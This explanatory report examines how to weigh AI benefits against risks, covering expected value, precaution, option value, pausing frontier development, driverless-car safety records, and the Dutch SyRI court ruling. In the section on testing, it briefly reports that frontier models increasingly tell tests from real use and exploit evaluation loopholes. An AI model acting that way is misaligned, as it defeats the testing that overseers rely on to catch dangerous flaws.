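# Weighing the benefits of AI against its risks, and when to slow or stop its development

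## What is being weighed, and the rules for deciding

The benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often come from the same ability. A program that finds flaws in software helps the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Governments, companies and researchers therefore have to weigh the good an AI system does against the harm it might do. They also argue about whether the companies building the most advanced systems should slow down or stop. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that in September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, all within nine hours.

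### One system, or the whole frontier

Deciding whether to put a particular AI system into use is similar to the decisions regulators make about cars, aircraft and medicines. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) should go through technical testing as airplanes do.

How fast frontier AI should advance is a separate question. An aviation authority certifies one type of aircraft at a time, and nobody asks it how fast aeronautics should advance. People ask this about AI partly because each new model may add only a little danger and pass its own review while the total danger grows, and partly because AI now helps to build AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May,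 although people still chose most of the problems worth working on. If AI took over the rest of the research, progress would speed itself up, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The main limit on its speed would then be compute, the chips and computing time that companies use to train and run AI. A regulator who reviewed finished models one by one might still be reviewing one model when the next was ready.

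### What goes on the scale

The benefits to be weighed are gains in health, income and knowledge, such as earlier diagnoses, fewer road deaths, cheaper services, new drugs and new science. They go to different people. A pedestrian gains from a safer car without buying one. Higher income goes first to the owners and customers of the firms that use AI, and to workers only where the gain in output raises their pay. Published knowledge is open to anyone able to use it.

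The harms fall just as unevenly. Accidents hurt users and bystanders, and misuse hurts the targets of fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. People whose tasks a machine takes over can lose their jobs, and may get nothing from the cheaper service that results. Concentrated power harms citizens, and Anthropic gives the examples of mass surveillance and manipulation tailored to each person. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them, could harm everybody, including people not yet born. Its worst form is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

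Evidence of AI's benefits and evidence of its risks arrive at different speeds. A hospital can count the tumours a program finds in its first year, but the signs of a rare disaster may be faint until it happens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest official attempt to synthesise such evidence. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel consists of nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Even with a perfect survey of the evidence, it would still be hard to add up lives, money and political freedom, because they have no common unit.

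### Expected value

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a year for ten years, until something better replaces it, but has a 10 percent chance of causing 50,000 deaths through an undiscovered flaw. Deploying it would save 10,000 lives and cause, on average, 5,000 deaths (a tenth of 50,000), so its expected value is 5,000 lives saved. Under this rule, deployment is better than refusal as long as the chance of disaster is below 20 percent.

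Risk managers apply the same reasoning to harms alone. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually monitoring AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. The paper adds that this risk can change with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of use, so it is not a property of the model alone. For example, the same medical program might be worth deploying in a hospital where doctors check its advice, but not as a phone app.

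There are good reasons to be uneasy about the figure of 5,000. It is an average that never actually occurs. Nine times in ten the system saves 10,000 people, and one time in ten it leaves the world 40,000 lives worse off. The people it saves and the people it kills may also be different people, which the sum doesn't show. Courts can refuse the trade altogether under the test of proportionality, which requires that an intrusion on a right have a sufficient purpose and go no further than that purpose needs. The result also depends on the 10 percent estimate. At 1 percent the expected value is 9,500 lives saved, and at 30 percent it is a loss of 5,000. For a technology without a record of past failures, the inputs to this calculation are mostly judgement.

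### Marginal risk

The risk to weigh is marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. People committed fraud and wrote computer viruses before AI existed, so blaming an AI system for all the fraud that involves it would overstate the harm. Benefits should be measured the same way, because a model that offers criminals nothing new may also offer patients nothing new. NTIA, a US government agency, applied the same definition to benefits in its 2024 report on models whose inner parameters, or weights, anyone can download.

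By this measure, a model that only repeats cheap and widely available capabilities adds very little risk, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The paper also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already existed. The increase in risk must be expressed as an absolute number because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from sharks.

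The result of a marginal risk assessment can depend entirely on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use or under discussion, including human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Almost any new model looks harmless when compared with one released a few months earlier, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which total risk rises while no single step looks alarming. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no baseline, because without the AI there is nothing to lose control of. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible way to judge whether one system helps criminals, but it is a poor guide to how fast frontier AI should advance.

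### Precaution and its critics

Many environmental treaties use the precautionary principle when nobody knows the probabilities. The principle has weaker and stronger versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued at a meeting in 1998, is stronger and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the Wingspread version would require a company to show that its model was safe before anyone used it.

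The best-known attack on the strong version is *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. In the medical example, approving the system might kill 50,000 people, and refusing it means that 10,000 patients die whom it would have saved. A regulator who must avoid every step that risks harm can neither approve nor refuse. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, assume that nature is benign, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities and ignore the side effects of regulation. For these reasons, they can easily overlook a patient who dies because nobody developed a treatment.

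This objection seems right about Wingspread as a universal rule, but it is much weaker against Rio. Rio's term "cost-effective" still leaves room to weigh costs and benefits, and the principle only rules out one bad excuse for doing nothing. Sunstein grants that precaution can work as insurance, and he cites cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly. A defender of precaution could add that the risks on the two sides may differ in kind, because deaths from delaying a medicine stop mounting once it arrives, while nothing could make up for extinction.

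Sunstein later built on that difference. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later, and that they should take special precautions against the worst case when it could be catastrophic. An option has a price, so under this version of the principle a regulator has to decide how much precaution is worth paying for.

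### Option value, and what a test is worth

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible choice until more is known. The idea entered environmental economics with Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated it for the simplest case. An owner can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, whereas leaving the land alone keeps both choices open for the next period, by which time the owner will have learned what each is worth. Write A and B for the later values of developing and preserving, and E for an average over everything the owner might learn. Then

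option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term describes an owner who learns the facts and then picks the better use. The second describes an owner who must choose based on averages. The difference cannot be negative, since knowing more before choosing never lowers the average result. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on the same idea under its technical name, gives the example of a forest. Preserving it yields 320 in total if it turns out to hold valuable genetic material and 60 if it does not. Waiting one period and then clearing the land yields 140. An owner who waits therefore gets 320 if the material is there and 140 if it is not, which at even odds averages 230. Promising today to preserve the forest forever averages 190.

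Fisher writes that postponement has value only because the owner learns something by waiting, and the OECD chapter concludes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Delay also loses the benefits the system would have provided had it arrived sooner. Testing the medical system before deployment illustrates both the gain and the loss. The example assumes that the test detects the dangerous flaw if it is there, that the developer then scraps the system, and that the ten years of usefulness keep running during the test.

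| Choice | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10,000 − 0.1 × 50,000 | 5,000 |
| One-year test that reveals the danger | 0.9 × 9,000 | 8,100 |
| One-year test that reveals nothing | 9,000 − 0.1 × 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Five-year test that reveals the danger | 0.9 × 5,000 | 4,500 |

The one-year test loses 1,000 lives through delay but brings information worth 4,100, a net gain of 3,100 over deploying now. The five-year test brings the same information but does worse than no test, because half of the system's useful life has passed by the time it ends. A test breaks even at just under four and a half years. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if people learn enough from it soon enough.

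A one-year test that caught the flaw only half the time would still be worth 6,050 lives, and the test stops being worthwhile only when its chance of catching the flaw falls below about 24 percent. The test can therefore be far from perfect and still be worthwhile, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could make the flaw harder to catch. The case for testing also depends on the chance of disaster. If that chance were 1 percent instead of 10, even a perfect one-year test would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

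The land model also assumes that only one of the choices is permanent. Releasing an AI model's weights is permanent because nobody can recall the copies, but a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Waiting also has permanent effects. In climate policy, the OECD notes, money spent on controls may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up while governments wait for better science may also be irreversible. The deaths of patients during a test are permanent too, so the calculation has to include them.

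### Pacing, pause and halt

One of the milder ways to delay the whole frontier is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, endorsing something like this. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety bars. Researchers would keep learning from new models under pacing, but the public would still bear whatever risk those models carried. Someone would also have to decide how fast development should go. After Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's own company was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

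A pause is a temporary stop to making models more capable. People could still use existing models, so they would lose only the improvements that further development would have brought. That loss may be smaller than it first looks. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, and notes that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The company favours having the option to pause, provided that rival developers also stop and can verify that the others have done so. If one laboratory stopped alone, the main effect would be to change which company was in front. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

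A halt has no end date, and governments would lift it only when stated conditions were met, such as proof that developers could keep a more capable system under control. In the medical example, a halt is like a test that runs until it produces a result, while a fixed-length pause is like one that ends on schedule regardless. A halt better protects against resuming development too early, but the losses from delay are much harder to estimate beforehand because nobody knows how many years it will take to meet the conditions.

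## Driverless cars: counting lives saved and lives lost

Road safety is one of the few fields in which the benefit and the harm of an AI system can be measured in the same unit. A driverless car avoids some crashes that a human driver would have had and causes others, and with enough data a regulator can subtract the crashes caused from the crashes avoided. The numbers are large, since more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016.

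### RAND's case for releasing early

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, asked how safe driverless cars should be before the public may use them. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

The comparison uses a simple model. Its user supplies assumptions about how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, whether older ones can be upgraded, how much people drive and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model then estimates road deaths for each year with and without driverless cars. As Kalra and Groves explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), it doesn't predict any of the inputs. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost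 Lives* (2017) works through two examples.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10 percent better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they cover 80 percent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, delay leads to 520,000 additional deaths, or 26,000 for each year of waiting. This is partly because the software improves with experience, so cars in wide use would improve faster than a small test fleet with safety drivers. But the early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones, so faster improvement can't explain most of the additional deaths. The larger cause seems to be that people replace their cars slowly, so a 20-year head start puts many more people in safe cars during the 2040s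 and 2050s.

Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 combinations of assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. Under the early policy, the cars are already safer than human drivers on the day of release, so they start saving lives at once unless they also lead people to drive much more. The result therefore depends on knowing that the cars are 10 percent safer, and RAND concedes that no accepted method existed for establishing this.

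Kalra didn't recommend release at the 10 percent mark either. A crash involving even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car. RAND states that neither the spouse nor those companies influenced the report.)

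### How many miles would prove a car safe

A year earlier, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, had calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Let R be the chance that a car completes a mile without a fatality. The chance that it completes n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times. To show with confidence C that the car is at least as safe as a chosen benchmark, it must drive

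n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a single death. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 0.9999999891. At 95 percent confidence, n comes to 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the easy case, in which nobody dies. A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, and the tester then has to tell two similar death rates apart. If H is the human rate and λ the lower rate of the driverless car, the distance needed is

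n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence and 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a car 20 percent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock got 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For a car 10 percent safer, which is the threshold in *The Enemy of Good*, the formula gives about 51 billion miles and more than 2,000 years. Americans drive that far in about six days.

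So no test fleet could show that a car had met RAND's lower threshold for deaths. Ordinary traffic would produce enough evidence quickly, but only after the cars were in general use. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, and detecting a 20 percent improvement in them takes 161 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods, such as simulation, and that even these would leave some uncertainty. They proposed pilot schemes and rules with scheduled reviews, so that regulators could change the requirements as evidence came in.

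### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has since produced the kind of evidence Kalra and Paddock wanted. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95 percent interval |
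|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are approximations calculated from its published counts using a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with the human rate taken as exact. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because Waymo had only three, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The result for injuries has been steady. The reduction was already 80 percent at 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

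The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo weights it towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. Many people never report minor injuries to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. That estimate is national and could be wrong for a given city, but without the correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction to the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which if anything understates its advantage over human drivers.

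The average driver may not be the right comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent human-driven cars with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Taxi drivers might be a better benchmark for a taxi service, but Waymo says that suitable public data don't exist.

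The record also covers a limited kind of driving. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' criticism that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand. None of the five places gets much snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had trouble. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes three cars that drove into closed construction zones and a fourth that tried to get past a police car slowing the traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. It recalled 4,488 vehicles. Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company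 had no final fix in late November.

The largest gap in the evidence is still on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few to measure an improvement with any confidence. Waymo therefore publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes. There is strong evidence that its cars prevent injuries on city streets. It is reasonable to infer from the drop in serious crashes that they also prevent deaths, but they haven't yet driven enough miles to confirm it.

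### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. On the evening of October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped. Its software had lost track of her and misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again and dragged her 20 feet, although one of its cameras could partly see her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

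Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructed the events from an investigation Cruise commissioned from a law firm. The robotaxi accelerated while the woman was crossing in front of it, which apparently broke California's road rules. Slowing down then might have prevented the collision, and waiting for a remote operator before moving again would have prevented the dragging.

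By 3:45 the next morning, at least 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging. The company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began. It played the full video for state and federal regulators, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the regulators apparently missed it or lost the connection. Cruise staff felt they had "dodged a bullet". The company's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also left out the dragging. Meanwhile, Cruise kept its cars on the road, citing its overall safety record and calling the crash an "edge case".

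California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, including that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise lost its chief executive and many other leaders, then cut 24 percent of its workforce. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, 2024). In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a further $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

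### Was it right to stop one operator?

Cruise's defence was essentially an argument from expected value. If its cars crashed less often than human drivers, taking them off the road after one terrible accident would lead to more injuries. The company had claimed 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, reached a different result using reports made to regulators before the accident. They counted 44 Cruise crashes in about 727,000 driverless miles in San Francisco, or roughly 60 per million miles, compared with 15.5 for Uber's human drivers and 14.1 for Waymo. The comparison with humans depends heavily on the benchmark. Cruise had used a human rate of one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million, which is four times the Uber figure.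 Chen and Shladover suspected that this estimate counted some crashes twice. Their own comparison may be unfair to Cruise, however, because driverless operators must report every crash, however minor, while Uber drivers may not report some of theirs.

Injuries are harder to overlook than scrapes, and Cruise looks better on injuries. Two of its 44 crashes hurt somebody, a rate of about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.7 for Uber. But two crashes are far too few to support a conclusion, and Chen and Shladover warn that the whole sample was too small. In October 2023, nobody could have known whether Cruise was safer on average.

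Even if it did, the suspension looks justified. Human drivers nationally cause about one death per 92 million miles, so a fleet as small as Cruise's would have saved only a fraction of a life during the months it was off the road, even if its cars never killed anyone. RAND's large numbers come from decades of mass adoption. The DMV didn't interrupt that, since Waymo went on driving and Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Meanwhile, the suspension removed the risk from a flaw that other Cruise cars presumably shared, because they ran the same kind of software.

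The false reports are an even stronger reason. Koopman suggests that the DMV was arguably reacting more to having been misled than to the accident itself. Regulators calculate crash rates from what operators tell them, so nobody can rely on a company's rate if it leaves out the most serious part of its worst crash.

Suspending Cruise could be called a double standard, since the Nissan's driver hit the woman first and fled, and nobody proposed to suspend human driving. That objection would be strong against a ban on all driverless cars, which would have punished Waymo for Cruise's conduct and caused the kind of halt that Kalra feared. It is much weaker against suspending one company that could apply to return once it had met the DMV's conditions.

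### Why the method doesn't carry over to frontier models

Crashes are frequent enough to measure. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes over 271 million miles, which is enough to estimate the reduction in such crashes to within a few percentage points. Each crash harms a limited number of people, so early mistakes can't outweigh the lives that better cars save later. The main exception would be a flaw or cyberattack that hit a whole fleet at once. Investigators can usually tell which car was involved, because it carries cameras and the operator has to file a report.

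A company can also update or withdraw every car it operates, but a recall helps only if the repair works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the company said the fix was fully in place. None of the incidents involved a reported collision, so the regulator could learn, without anyone getting hurt, that the repair might have failed.

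Some uses of frontier models fit this pattern. A company that uses one to answer customers' questions can count the wrong answers, compare them with those of its human staff and switch the model off. The dangers behind calls to slow AI development are different. Someone who loses money to fraud or a cyberattack often can't tell which model helped the attacker, if any did, and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

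AI catastrophes have no known rate comparable to the crash rate for cars, and a clean record would prove little. Under Kalra and Paddock's first formula, developers would need 299 releases in a row without a catastrophe to establish with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one is below 1 percent per release. This calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk, but frontier models become more capable each time. RAND could recommend learning from cars already on the road because a country can survive the crashes, whereas nobody would be able to use the lessons of an existential catastrophe.

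## SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system: rights as a limit on the weighing

Courts that protect individual rights may reject a system even if its total benefits exceed its total harms. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication), which the Dutch government used to search its records for signs of fraud. The court agreed that fighting fraud was a good purpose, but found that the law did too little to protect the people whose records the government searched.

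### How SyRI worked

SyRI linked records that different parts of the government already held. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, would ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project, usually in a particular neighbourhood. The judgment of The Hague District Court (2020) lists 17 categories of data they could combine, including work, taxes, property, benefits, pensions, debts and education.

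An agency called the Information Bureau replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the records with a set of risk indicators. Each indicator carried points, and a case whose total reached a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. The bureau decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which people or companies should get a "risk report". A risk report wasn't a finding of fraud, and officials couldn't penalise anyone on the basis of the report alone. But it could stay on a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask to see it.

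The government gave only a few examples of indicators, which are summarised in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Two people registered at different addresses might be living together and so claiming too much. A bank balance that rose sharply within a year might point to hidden assets. The government refused to reveal the full risk model, the algorithm that compared the records or the way the inspectorate analysed the hits, even to Parliament. In AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*, the ministry explains that lawbreakers who knew what the inspectorate was looking for would know which data to concentrate on.

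That is a fair reason for hiding the indicators, but it doesn't explain why the government also withheld how it had tested them. Publishing the share of flagged people who turned out to be honest wouldn't have helped anyone cheat.

From 2015 the government launched five SyRI projects, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. It admitted in court that it had used the system only in "problem districts". The Capelle project produced 113 risk reports, according to AlgorithmWatch. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that Rotterdam's mayor had stopped one project because "it went too far", and that it was unclear whether the system had detected any fraud in the four other areas.

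### The judgment, step by step

A coalition of civil-rights groups sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of several listed purposes and is "necessary in a democratic society". To meet this last condition, which includes proportionality, the interference must answer a pressing social need, achieve a purpose that no milder measure could, and strike a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion.

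Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court first considered how serious the interference was. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the law excluded. The government also had no duty to tell residents that it had processed their data or filed a risk report about them. It only had to announce each project in the official gazette and let people consult the register if they asked.

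The court left open whether the law was clear and accessible enough to count as a proper legal basis, because the law failed on other grounds. It accepted the law's purpose, since welfare depends on public money and on people's willingness to pay for others. It also found a pressing social need. The state had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody disputed the figures.

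The coalition replied that SyRI hadn't worked and that stricter checks on applications would prevent fraud at the start. The court rejected both arguments. It found nothing in European case law that required the state to prove in advance that SyRI would be effective, and it thought the coalition had offered too few facts to show that stricter checks would be enough.

The court found that SyRI failed the fair balance test. It acknowledged the state's safeguards: a closed list of data categories, codes in place of names, deadlines for deleting data and a duty of confidentiality. But it couldn't check how the risk model worked or whether anyone had validated it. A person named in a risk report would have struggled to mount a defence for the same reason. The secrecy also made it impossible to tell whether the model treated low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

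There was also no independent body to decide beforehand whether a project needed so much data. Each participating body judged whether its own records were needed, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The court indicated that other safeguards might have made up for a secret model, so a government that couldn't publish its indicators might still have satisfied the court by letting an outside body inspect them.

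The court found that the law provided no reliable way to tell whether SyRI's intrusion was justified. Under Article 8, that was enough for the court to declare SyRI's legal provisions non-binding, without finding that the system did more harm than good. The ruling was narrow in other ways too. The court left the general law on sharing data between agencies in place, didn't forbid risk profiling as such, and rejected the coalition's request for the risk models used in two of the projects. The government didn't appeal and stopped using SyRI. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that a more transparent system might survive a similar challenge.

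### How proportionality differs from adding up

In an expected-value calculation, a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Proportionality instead requires a measure to pass every one of a series of tests, so a measure that takes more data than it needs fails even if its purpose is very good.

Another Dutch fraud algorithm can illustrate the difference. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that it had flagged 100 people, half of whom were cheating. Suppose that each fraud discovered saves €10,000, and that investigating an honest person does harm worth €2,000. The net gain is then

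50 × €10,000 − 50 × €2,000 = €400,000

and the algorithm is worth using unless the harm to each honest person exceeds €10,000. A court applying Article 8 would also ask whether officials could have found the same 50 cheats with fewer records, and whether the 50 honest people could discover why officials had investigated them and correct any mistake. If each discovered fraud saved €20,000, the net gain would rise to €900,000, but the answers to those questions would stay the same.

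Proportionality still involves weighing benefits against harms, especially at the stage of fair balance. It can even be more lenient than a cost-benefit analysis. The €1 billion that impressed the court was an estimate of how much welfare fraud existed, and an economist would have asked how much of it SyRI found. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites a Dutch newspaper report that the system had not uncovered a single case. If that was right, SyRI would also have failed an expected-value test, since it had no benefit to offset even a small harm.

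Appelman and colleagues also criticise the judgment for concentrating on transparency, which is only a precondition for deciding whether the intrusion is acceptable. Publishing the model would let people see a bias against immigrants but wouldn't remove it. They add that courts reviewing human rights check that such a system has a legitimate aim, but otherwise hardly question the policy behind it. Soon after the ruling, the Dutch government proposed a broader law on sharing and analysing data, which critics called "Super SyRI". The areas it covered included financial fraud and organised crime, and ministers could have added welfare fraud by decree. The bill had reached the Senate by 2021.

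### The same logic in the EU AI Act

The Hague court reviewed SyRI years after its first use. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk, so part of the weighing happens before a system is used.

Article 5 bans some uses outright, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile, and collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. A company can't escape these bans by showing that its product would save money or catch criminals. But legislators did consider benefits when they decided what to ban. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding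 a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

The Act allows high-risk uses of AI, such as helping to decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, but sets conditions. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and assign trained people to oversee them.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must complete one before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect and how it could harm them. They must also describe who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national regulator.

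This would fix some of SyRI's faults, but the organisation that wants to use the system would make the first judgement, which is close to the arrangement the court found inadequate. Article 27 doesn't require the regulator's approval, or even a finding that the benefits justify the harm.

The Act might not cover SyRI. It would normally treat a system that helps officials withdraw or reclaim benefits as high-risk. But the state described SyRI as a "simple decision tree", and the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Nobody outside the government can tell whether SyRI was such a program without seeing its model.

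Most of these conditions don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). That was six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates for the listed high-risk uses and for two additional bans.

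| Part of the Act | Start date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Listed high-risk uses, including the Article 27 assessment | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 | Does not yet apply |
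| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2028, moved from 2027 | Does not yet apply |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed the requirements without fixing this. The delay also postpones safeguards while agencies go on using the systems, so until December 2027 the people assessed with them must rely on older protections, such as data protection law and Article 8.

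### The people a banned system would have helped

One objection to rights tests is that they protect the people a system might harm but overlook those it would have helped. Undetected fraud takes money from taxpayers and honest claimants. SyRI's neighbourhood projects were also meant to find people who needed care but avoided asking for it. These people could not easily have sued the government for failing to find them. They resemble the patients in Sunstein's criticism of precaution, who die because nobody developed a treatment. Without the algorithm, officials may also go back to investigating fraud through tips and hunches, which can be less accurate and more prejudiced.

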